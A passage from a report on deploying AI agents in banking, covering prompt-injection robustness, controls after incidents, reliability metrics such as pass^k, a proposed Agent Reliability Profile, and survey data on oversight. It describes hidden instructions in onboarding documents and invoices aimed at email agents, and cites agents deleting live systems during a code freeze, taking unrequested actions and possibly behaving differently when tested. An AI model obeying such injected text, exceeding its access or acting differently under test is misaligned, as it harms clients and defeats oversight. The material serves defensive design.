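Newer models resist these attacks much better. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. In June 2026, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against coding agents using Fable 5, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark that tests resistance to injected instructions.

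A success rate of 0.41 percent still poses a risk because an attacker can try again. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 56 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios, but a criminal would look for those scenarios.

Attack success rates from different developers are hard to compare. Early in 2026, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic reported separate rates for four types of agent, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without that breakdown or the effect of repeated attempts. Results also depend on the attackers' skill. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including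 a version of Gemini 4 that no other known benchmark had broken. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but one working example per model is enough to support its result.

### Which control would have held

A better model makes each of these failures less likely, while the controls in the table work even when the model fails.

| Incident | Narrower access | Separate approval for irreversible acts | Backup beyond the agent's reach | Outside text kept away from sensitive data and tools |
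|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a login for a test database only | Yes, if the approver could see that the data was live | Limits the loss | No outside text involved |
| PocketOS | Yes, a token that could only edit web addresses | Yes, if the agent couldn't approve its own request | Limits the loss | No outside text involved |
| Kiro | Yes, a role that couldn't delete the live system | Yes, and Amazon has since required peer review | Might shorten the interruption | No outside text involved |
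| EchoLeak | Partly, since Copilot could have leaked less | Only if somebody checked everything that left the company | No | Yes |
| Bunq test | Partly, since the message would have had fewer real details | No, because the assistant only answered a question | No | Yes, if the description never reached the model |

Backups are the cheapest protection against deletion because they work whatever the cause, but they can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the data. Approval steps also help less against leaks than against deletions. Deletions are rare enough for a reviewer to examine, whereas an assistant may give thousands of answers a day, any of which could leak data.

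An uploaded onboarding document is untrusted text, however official it looks. Suppose the tile importer's ownership chart contains hidden instructions to rate the company as low risk. If the same agent reads the chart, sets the rating, and can open other clients' files and write to applicants, those instructions could change the rating or even make the agent leak another client's data. The bank can instead give the chart to a model that has no tools and may return only names, percentages and page numbers. Ordinary code then checks the percentages and calculates the rating. The hidden instructions can still make the model leave out an owner or report a false percentage, so the bank also has to check the company register. The agent that writes to the applicant needs a list of missing documents but no access to anyone else's file.

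**A supplier's invoice** can combine ordinary fraud with an instruction for the agent. On October 22, 2026, the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000, many of them sent to financial controllers, with text that an email agent could see but people couldn't. Trent (2026) adds in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that the emails included invented earlier replies and a discount that was about to expire. Agentic CPA suggests having a model without tools extract the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date, so that the agent with payment tools never sees the email. The name is the weakest field because it is free text and could contain an instruction, so code should accept only names already on the supplier list. The paying agent should also be able to use only confirmed bank accounts, as in the furniture maker's case. An invoice from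 a company the firm never hired would then match no supplier, and the software would refuse the payment even if the agent followed the hidden text.

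## Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough for a workflow

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so an agent can take different steps with two identical files, opening one account correctly and mishandling the next. A successful demonstration shows that the agent can do the task, but a bank with thousands of applicants needs to know how often it will do it correctly.

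### From one success to eight in a row

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed measuring an agent's reliability with **pass^k**, the probability that it completes the same task correctly in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks in the test. Programmers had mostly used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits someone who can generate ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit payments, because a bank can't send a payment ten times and keep the best one.

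To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

C(c,k) / C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent completes a task in 9 of 10 attempts and the bank wants to know about eight in a row. There are 45 ways to choose eight attempts out of ten, and 9 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.2.

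An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 0.43 probability of succeeding in all of eight attempts (0.9 to the eighth power). The estimate above is lower, but over many sets of ten attempts the estimates average 0.43. Sometimes the agent succeeds in all ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 1, and sometimes it fails twice or more, which gives almost 0. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would, on average, make the agent look more reliable than it is.

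The same average success rate can conceal very different agents.

| Success rate on each task | Average | Eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the last row would be the easiest for a bank to use, as long as the bank can recognise the tasks that the agent always fails. If these are all applications from trusts, for example, the bank can send those applications to its staff. The agent in the top row may fail on any file, so the bank can't tell in advance which files to send to staff.

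### Small errors over many steps

The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 82 percent of the time, since 0.99 to the twentieth power is 0.82. This assumes errors are independent and nobody corrects them, which is often untrue.

Agents do correct some of their errors. If a database rejects a badly written query, the agent can usually write another. If checks and retries fix half of all errors, the success rate for 20 steps rises to about 90 percent.

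Errors also tend to cluster in difficult files. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 95 percent of files but gets every fifth step wrong in the remaining 5 percent. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but it now completes about 95 percent of the files.

The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because an agent may do worse late in a long task, once its context window has filled up. A company that tests each step separately, with clean inputs, won't notice this, so it has to test the whole workflow from start to finish.

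### Tests with simulated customers

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created τ-bench. In each test, a language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to return a water bottle or change a flight. The agent has a written policy and tools that change a simulated database. At the end, ordinary code compares the database with the only outcome the policy allows and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information, so nobody has to judge whether the conversation went well.

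In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the 115 retail tasks on one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 percent. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models now routinely complete more than 80 percent of the retail, airline and telecom tasks.

An agent can break the rules and still leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass their test after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the policy forbids. A bank's agent could likewise skip a required check and still open the right account, and a test based only on the account would not detect the skipped check.

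The tests themselves have had faults. Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's setup contained examples from the test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* now also scores agents on a cleaned set of airline tasks, with separate grades for consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version, includes corrections from users. Small differences between older scores are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

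### The banking tasks

The newer banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the workflows in this report. They are set in an imaginary bank with 698 documents about its products and internal procedures. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and one requires 33 calls. The documents describe 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding them there.

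In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the two requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

When the test appeared in March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the best results, with 25.5 percent on one attempt and, using a different search method, 13.4 percent on four in a row (pass^4). Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent on one attempt and 20.6 percent on four in a row. In the newest results, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists the Chinese model Qwen3.8 Max first, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, with 51.3 percent, double the best score of less than a year earlier.

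If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4 percent chance of success on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 2 percent of them. The actual figure is ten times higher, so the model must complete some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A bank could start by giving an agent only the tasks it does reliably.

Occasional errors in single tool calls can't explain the low scores, because an agent that got 99 percent of its calls right would complete roughly 91 percent of tasks of average length. Finding the right documents is only part of the problem. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best one completed only 39.7 percent of tasks.

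Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures by cause. In about 23 percent of failures, the agent searched badly or guessed what the customer meant instead of asking. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards. About 14.5 percent involved products that affect one another, and about 5 percent involved steps done in the wrong order. In about 4 percent, the agent accepted a claim it could have checked, such as a customer's statement that the bank had approved all her disputes. Sierra also found that some agents took the right action and then another that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card.

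Agents that score 51 percent on this test could fail more or fewer than half of a real bank's customers. Many of the test conversations involve unusual cases by design, while most real requests are simpler. But the simulated customers write clearly and know what they want, which makes them easier to understand than real ones. Reviewers checked 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the simulated customer made an error that could have caused a correct agent to fail.

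In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, replaced the banking tasks in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. AutomationBench-AA measures how many of a task's objectives an agent achieves in simulated business software without breaking a rule.

### Freelance projects and elementary questions

Progress has been much faster on the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which measures the share of real freelance projects on which evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

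Any claim about what agents can't do may therefore be out of date within months. A client who commissions a freelance design looks at it and can send it back, but nobody at a bank looks at most repaired payments again. A bank therefore needs a higher success rate or a better way of finding the failures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer the same question and close variants of it correctly on every attempt. All five solved every group of related questions at least once, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

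The questions are harder for models than a random selection, because each group started from a question that at least one model got wrong. They are also single questions rather than tasks with tools. The result still matters for client checks, because an onboarding agent has to read scanned shareholder lists and ownership charts, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved pictures. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

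A bank can use the same method on its own cases. It could give the agent the tile importer's papers in a different order, with a rotated scan or with the owners' names changed, and check whether the file stays correct. For agents that only recommend a decision, an index by Artificial Analysis includes a test of whether reordering or rewording the options changes the answer.

### Failures that the agent reports

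Most of these scores don't measure how serious a failure is, which matters a great deal to a bank. In the τ-bench family, an agent that asks for help with a task it should have finished gets the same failing score as one that enters false data.

Suppose a bank has two agents that each process 1,000 client files. The confident agent gets 950 right and 50 wrong, without flagging any of the errors. The cautious agent gets 850 right, passes 140 to staff and gets 10 wrong. The bank should probably choose the cautious agent, even though it scores 85 percent and the confident one scores 95. At 20 minutes a file, staff can finish the 140 difficult files in about 47 hours, whereas finding the confident agent's 50 errors would mean checking all 1,000 files, which takes more than 330 hours.

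The bank also has to decide which errors it can accept. In τ-bench, choosing a slightly worse savings account and closing the wrong account each count as one failure. A bank therefore cannot tell from a general success rate whether an agent is good enough for a particular job.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues, whose autonomy tiers this report uses, propose a way to answer that question for one deployment at a time. Their working draft of September 2026 describes an Agent Reliability Profile, a short signed document backed by a package of evidence. They wrote the draft partly because US regulators had left AI agents out of their new guidance on model risk. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the work.

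Like the tier, the profile applies to one deployment. A vendor's test results can be part of the evidence, but they can't replace tests of the agent as the bank has set it up. The description of the deployment includes the model version, the software around it, the tools, logins and settings, and the accountable person.

Each profile makes one claim, which is that the agent works reliably within a stated operating boundary. For a deployment D, Hsu and colleagues write this boundary as

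S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is the autonomy tier. O is the **operational design domain**, the setting the agent is meant to work in, including the task, data, customers, country and cost of failure. The term comes from automated driving, where a system may be safe on motorways but not in city traffic. A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take. The bank chooses them from twelve classes of action, from reading a record to starting other agents. C is the **control envelope**, the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval gates and logs. The draft lists 55 safeguards.

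The full profile adds the evidence, the issuer's signature, a period of validity and a set of **floors**, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It must not invent a single fact in its draft reports, however good they are on average.

In both worked examples, the profile is valid for one month or until something important changes. These changes include a new model that could alter the behaviour the bank tested, a new type of task, a more dangerous kind of action, wider access, a new owner, the removal of a critical control, or a change in how agents delegate work to each other.

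A profile can have one of three levels of assurance.

| Level | What happens | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | This is what the bank believes it has deployed |
| 2, validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed in the bank's tests |
| 3, verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests | The same, from someone other than the bank |

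Even Level 1 can uncover problems, because it compares what the bank wrote with what it configured. If a policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's login also allows it to change records, the profile has to record the conflict. At Level 2, the bank tests what the agent can actually do and how it copes with failing tools, contradictory instructions, hidden text in documents and colleagues who are slow to take over.

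The bank can reach different levels for the tier, the domain, the actions and the controls, but the lowest one sets the level of the whole profile. An outside assessor's approval of the agent's access rights therefore can't make up for an untested claim about human review. Agents that an independent assessor has run in a shared test environment can get a separate label. It lets banks compare agents but adds nothing to what they know about how an agent behaves in their own systems.

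### A profile for an onboarding agent

Hsu and colleagues list account opening as one of 52 uses, but they don't work through it in detail. If a bank had an agent that prepared files on small companies such as the tile importer, the agent's profile might look like this.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tier (T) | T2. The agent prepares the whole file, and an analyst approves each entry before it goes into the client record |
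| Domain (O) | Companies registered in one country, with at most two layers of ownership and papers in English. Trusts are out of scope |
| Permitted actions (A⁺) | Read documents and registers, calculate, draft the file, recommend a risk rating, write case notes |
| Prohibited actions (A⁻) | Accept or reject a client, set the final rating, contact the applicant, report suspicions to the authorities, change access rights, start other agents |
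| Controls (C) | Access to the current applicant's file only, ordinary code for ownership percentages, an approval gate, a complete log |
| Evidence | 300 test files with known answers, eight runs of each, and the analysts' approval log |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited action, no invented owner, no missed owner above the legal threshold, a stop at every trust |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, instructions, tools, access or accountable manager changes |
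| Level | 2, since the bank ran the tests itself |

Evidence against any part of the boundary would falsify the claim, even if no client has come to harm.

| Part of the claim | What would falsify it |
|---|---|
| An analyst approves each entry | Analysts accept nearly everything within seconds and catch only 3 of 20 planted errors, so the agent really works at T3 |
| The agent stays in its domain | It receives a trust deed and completes the file instead of stopping |
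| It can't set the final rating | Its login can change that field, even if the agent has never done so |
| Ordinary code calculates ownership | The design document describes the code, but the running system lets the model do the arithmetic |
| It doesn't invent owners | One invented owner appears in 2,400 test runs |

This is more useful than "95 percent accurate" because someone can check each line. A security engineer can look up the login's access rights in minutes, and a manager can plant errors in next week's files.

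The profile would still miss some serious faults. For example, every line in the table could remain true even if the agent recommended higher risk ratings for owners with foreign names. Hsu and colleagues leave fairness, explainability, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. To check for this bias, the bank would need a separate test that changes only the owner's name and compares the ratings.

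### Platforms that create agents

The onboarding agent has a fixed list of tools, but many agents no longer do, because employees build them on a shared platform and change them often. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY's Eliza and a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. A single profile covering every agent on such a platform would be too vague to test, while a separate profile for each agent would miss faults in the platform itself. For example, if the standard login gives too much access, every agent that uses it has the same weakness.

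They therefore propose a **Platform Baseline Profile**, which states the limits on any agent on the platform, such as its highest possible tier and the actions unavailable to it. The platform must enforce these limits in software, offer tools only from a controlled register, and keep each session away from data it isn't authorized to use. It must also record what every session was able to do, track versions, and identify which agents a change will affect.

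Each agent's profile then refers to the baseline, so the bank doesn't have to test the same safeguards thousands of times. An outside assessor could verify the platform once, while the bank generates most of the profiles automatically at Level 1. The baseline covers only containment, so an agent that stays within its limits can still produce useless client files.

The drawback is that a single counterexample falsifies the baseline. If one agent gets past the platform's limits, the profiles of all the others lapse too, because they rely on the same safeguard. A bank could lose the assurance for thousands of agents in an afternoon. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this concentration of risk and say that nobody yet knows how to test such platforms thoroughly at scale.

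### What the tests cost, and what they miss

Hsu and colleagues list eight limitations of their proposal. It excludes some subjects and depends on platforms. A profile describes an agent at one moment, but agents keep changing, and test environments are simpler than real ones. Banks assess themselves at the two lower levels and have an incentive to choose flattering classifications. Nobody has established which patterns in an approval log prove careful review, and a bank could misuse planted errors to punish its staff. The lists of tasks, actions and controls will need constant maintenance.

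A more basic problem is that tests can miss rare errors. If the onboarding agent makes no serious mistake on any of the 300 test files, its true error rate on such files could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Among 100,000 applicants, that would be 1,000 serious mistakes. Running each file eight times shows whether the agent is consistent, but it doesn't test the agent on new kinds of files.

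As with payment repairs, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 files. Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of research tasks for financial analysts, gives a rough idea of the cost. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November 2026 with 69.5 percent, at $4.83 per test. At that price, running 30,000 files once would cost about $145,000, while the 2,400 runs in the example would cost less than $12,000. Preparing the files would cost more. If an analyst needed an hour to create each one and establish the correct answer, 30,000 files would take about 15 years of full-time work. A few hundred files that focus on the most feared mistakes would cost far less, but they can't show how often these mistakes will happen with ordinary applicants.

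Frequent changes make this more expensive. Han found that a new model release can change an agent's verdicts, so it is reasonable to require another test. Somebody has to process the applications while the bank runs it. A bank that has kept enough trained analysts can suspend the agent for a week, but one that has reduced its staff because of the agent will be tempted to declare the change unimportant. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled which changes need a full test and which need only a partial one.

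Some banks may not be able to complete a profile, because the method depends on listing every tool an agent can reach. That may be difficult in a bank that runs old and new systems side by side. Hsu and colleagues want such deployments to receive close scrutiny and ask readers whether the framework should accommodate them.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as some of Andon Labs' shop agents seem to have done. The bank could test the agent on real files with the names removed, which would look less artificial than invented ones, and compare the results with a sample of the agent's daily work.

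### Whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents

Nobody has yet shown that agents with good profiles cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question and propose introducing the method in stages. Banks would first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words, then write Level 1 profiles for real agents and see whether anybody uses them. If the profiles cost too much or don't help with decisions, the project would stop.

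Past incidents offer some support. A Level 1 profile of Replit's agent would have had to record the conflict between the code freeze and the agent's access to live data. The PocketOS case is less clear, because a profile would have included the powerful token only if somebody had known it was there. These examples are also easy to pick in hindsight, and they don't show how many harmless agents would have had the same conflicts.

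A proper test of whether profiles reduce serious incidents would compare many agents over time, but such incidents are probably too rare for one bank to do this alone. Suppose that 1 percent of deployments without a profile have a serious incident each year, and that a profile halves this rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 deployments in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. Agents on the same platform wouldn't count as fully separate cases, because they share its faults. Banks would have to pool their incident reports, including those that reflect badly on them.

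They could get an answer sooner from the logs of prohibited actions that the controls blocked, since agents should attempt such actions much more often than they cause losses. If agents that do well in the tests don't attempt fewer of these actions in daily work, the tests are measuring the wrong things.

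## Deployment and oversight in surveys and usage data

Banks publish very little about how often their agents fail or how often a control stops them. The claim that companies deploy agents faster than they can oversee them therefore rests mostly on surveys of what managers believe about their own companies. Evidence from usage logs, which record what agents and their users do, is more mixed.

### What the surveys asked

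Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Deloitte concluded that agents "are scaling faster than the guardrails". Only 21 percent of respondents reported a mature governance model for agents, while 74 percent expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027. According to Deloitte, the other companies lack safeguards such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a full audit trail.

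The 21 percent figure reflects the governance companies had in 2025, while the 74 percent figure reflects the agents they expected to have in 2027, so they had up to two years to close the gap. The companies without mature governance may also include many that had no agents to govern.

Survey respondents' forecasts can be far off, too. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14 percent said it had.

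McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey uses "scaling" to mean the stage after experiments and pilots.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a separate survey of about 500 organisations, covers oversight. Its respondents, who answered between December 2025 and January 2026, were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. The organisations' average maturity in responsible use of AI in general, including strategy, data and risk management, was 2.3 on a four-level scale, up from 2.0 in 2025. About a third reached level three or higher in their controls on agents. McKinsey added this part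 of the scale only in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to show whether those controls are catching up or falling further behind.

A KPMG survey in June 2026 found that 51 percent of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which cites Reuters and gives no sample size. BCG examined 26 systemically important banks, some worldwide and others in their own country, according to the news report *Banken* (2026). These banks have large technology budgets and close supervision, so their results wouldn't tell us much about a regional lender.

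### Why the figures disagree

BNY's agent count depends heavily on how an agent is defined. The bank had about 140 digital employees in March 2026. By November it was running more than 400 "AI-enabled solutions" on its Eliza platform, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). Forrester reports that more than one in three BNY employees, or many thousands of people, has built a custom agent. If a survey asked BNY how many agents it has, the bank could defensibly base its answer on any of these figures.

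Some surveys define agents. McKinsey, for example, asked about systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Respondents still have to decide whether their own company's chatbot qualifies, and many seem to apply the term loosely. In Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three quarters of business leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have anything in meaningful production beyond what Forrester calls "agentish" chatbots.

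The software company ChapsVision found a much higher figure. In its report *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), 51 percent of 740 senior leaders at large enterprises say they have agents in live production. The company itself is sceptical and presents the result under a heading about an adoption "misconception". KPMG's figure for banks is also 51 percent, but it refers to pilots rather than live production.

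Announcements by AI developers are even harder to compare. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 all use Claude, according to Anthropic, and that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. These figures describe the use of a language model but don't show whether it only sorts the emails or also acts on them. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating claims of adoption with caution, because there is no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return.

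A better measure would be the share of a company's work that agents do. BNY's finance chief, Dermot McDonogh, gives figures close to this in *BNY skipped the 'tokenmaxxing' craze. Here's what AI metrics it tracks instead* (Estrada, 2026). He reports that AI supports 25 percent of client onboarding and reviews roughly 70 percent of payment screening for restricted parties. But "supports" could mean that AI summarises a passport or prepares the whole file, and neither figure shows how often a person makes the decision.

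Survey results also depend on who answers. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 72 percent of the respondents who use AI in their own work were executives or senior managers. They know the budget and the strategy but may not know that someone in accounts payable has connected an agent to the department's mailbox.

McKinsey's governance scores have a related weakness, because they are based on what people report about their own organisations. Someone who runs a governance programme may overrate it, or describe it as inadequate to get a bigger budget. A company can also rate itself lower as it improves, since it often discovers missing controls only when it begins to keep proper logs.

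Many of the surveys' sponsors sell related products. Osterman Research surveyed 750 people for AvePoint, which sells data governance software. The resulting report, *The State of AI 2026* (2026), found that 21.1 percent of organisations can't account for agents that employees use without permission. For AI tools in general, the share that can't tell whether employees use unapproved ones rose from 6.3 percent in 2025 to 17.6 percent. The summary concludes that organisations are looking for a "trust layer" for AI.

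Deloitte, McKinsey and KPMG advise companies on both adopting and controlling AI, so a survey that finds rapid adoption and weak governance helps them sell both services. This doesn't make the answers false, and Osterman's finding is plausible because employees can now set up an agent in an afternoon. But the firms' commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on opinion.

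### What users of agents actually do

The best public evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic, which also sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on logs from late 2025 and early 2026. It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval of everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of their sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

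This probably reflects growing trust in part, but the comparison is between different groups of people. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had to start about five a day. Such heavy users may have been impatient with approval requests from the beginning.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this difference as experienced users supervising the agent while it works instead of approving its actions beforehand. This is plausible, although not every interruption is a form of oversight. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because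 the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed.

Supervising an agent while it works suits programming, because a developer who notices a bad change can usually reverse it. It suits payments much less, because an employee who interrupts an agent even two seconds after it releases a wire transfer is too late to stop the transfer.

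Users who still approve each action may not be examining it closely. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93 percent approval rate for agents' permission requests, though a very good agent would also have a high one.

Eighty percent of the tool calls by customers' agents showed signs of at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

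These figures are reassuring, but the averages don't show how often agents take irreversible actions with no person involved, which is the combination that matters most. The 0.8 percent of sampled calls that were irreversible comes to about 8,000. If people supervised these as often as other calls, roughly 2,200 went ahead without anyone involved. If companies reserve human approval for irreversible actions, as they should, the number is much lower. It could also be higher if irreversible actions are more common in complex tasks, where people were involved in only 67 percent of calls, compared with 87 percent for the simplest tasks.

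The sample is also weak evidence about banks, because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering and no more than a few percent from finance. A coding agent may read and edit dozens of files before it does anything permanent. An agent that answers questions about payments might make ten tool calls for each client, the last of them to send an email, which Anthropic counts as irreversible. A tenth of that agent's actions would then be irreversible, more than ten times the average.

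Claude itself classified the calls and rated their risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit on their own scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic can't tell whether these trades were real or simulated. If they were real, a bank's risk committee would probably consider 2.2 too low. There may also be more oversight than the logs show, because an employee could be reviewing the agent's output in a system that Anthropic can't see.

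The table puts the different stages of adoption side by side.

| Stage | Recent figures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting | 51% of banks in KPMG's survey, June 2026 | How many pilots ever handle a real client's money or papers |
| Production use | 40% of large and 22% of smaller companies are scaling agents in at least one function (Tinkoff and colleagues); 51% of large enterprises report live agents (ChapsVision) | What share of the work agents do, and what they may do alone |
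| Use without approval at the time | No figure from these surveys; no sign of a person in 27% of the tool calls studied by Anthropic | Whether those calls only read data or also changed something |

The last row matters most for judging oversight, and many companies would struggle to fill it in even for themselves. Only 10 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index provide detailed traces, and a company that uses one of the others may be unable to count how often its agent acted without approval. The index records what developers disclose about their products, so it can't show which extra controls a bank has added.

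### BNY lets staff build agents, and Goldman restricts them

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs changed its internal guidance to largely reserve advanced coding tools for engineers and the quantitative specialists it calls "strats". Traders and bankers had been using Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools for months.

*Goldman Sachs* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the press reports that followed in early November. Traders had used the tools to monitor the flow of clients' trades and produce texts and charts. They have no in-house replacement, their work is slower again, and some are annoyed. As recently as July, Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, had praised employees outside the technology department for building software this way and handing it to the developers.

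Goldman cites productivity and risk management as its reasons for taking AI tools away from traders and bankers. Cornelißen finds this explanation weak and suspects that the bank's rules and training were the real problem. Harrison (2026), in *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, is more sympathetic and expects other institutions to do the same for good reasons.

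A bank that lets thousands of employees build their own programs may end up with more than its engineers can inspect. Suppose a trader builds a small program to track clients' orders, and within weeks the whole desk relies on it. If the trader then leaves, nobody knows which data it reads, whether its totals are right or who should fix it, which is a nuisance even with one program. An agent built this way would be unprofiled on Hsu and colleagues' scale.

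Goldman restricts its staff by job, while BNY restricts employees by what they have learned and by the platform they use. More than a third of BNY's employees have built an agent, and they build on the Eliza platform, within its access limits. More than 1,400 employees completed 40-hour live courses in 2025. Estrada reports that staff progress through three levels of AI proficiency, the highest of which requires formal training and a test, and that access to more advanced models depends on expertise.

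Other banks have set different limits. PYMNTS reports that the Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code, and that Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers but holds the developers responsible for the code they submit. Deutsche Bank's rule gives developers a reason to read the assistant's code, but no extra time to do so.

This evidence doesn't show which bank is safer, because Goldman hasn't published how many faulty tools its traders built and BNY hasn't published how often its employees' agents fail. Goldman's decision to take the tools away can support two opposite conclusions. Traders had powerful tools for months before the bank decided that the risk was too high, which suggests that its controls had lagged. But the tools were evidently useful, so removing them suggests that caution now keeps adoption below what the technology allows.

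### Whether controls lag or caution holds companies back

The maturity scores are not the only support for the view that controls lag dangerously. Forrester reports that more than half of enterprises have a problem with agents spreading beyond central control, even after adopting the AI risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. Forrester argues that a policy document can't control a system that calls tools by itself, and the Replit and PocketOS incidents support this. McKinsey also found that companies do less about almost every kind of AI risk than their own risk assessments warrant.

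McKinsey also reports that companies have lost confidence in how they respond to incidents, but the evidence for this is weak. Only about 8 percent of the organisations, or around 40 of the 500 surveyed, reported an AI incident. Almost 60 percent of those rated the response as "satisfactory or negative", a category that combines people who were reasonably content with people who weren't. With 40 answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points in either direction.

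The opposite view is that companies restrict agents more than they need to. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1 percent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so users' trust and ambition probably limited turn length more than the models' abilities did. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

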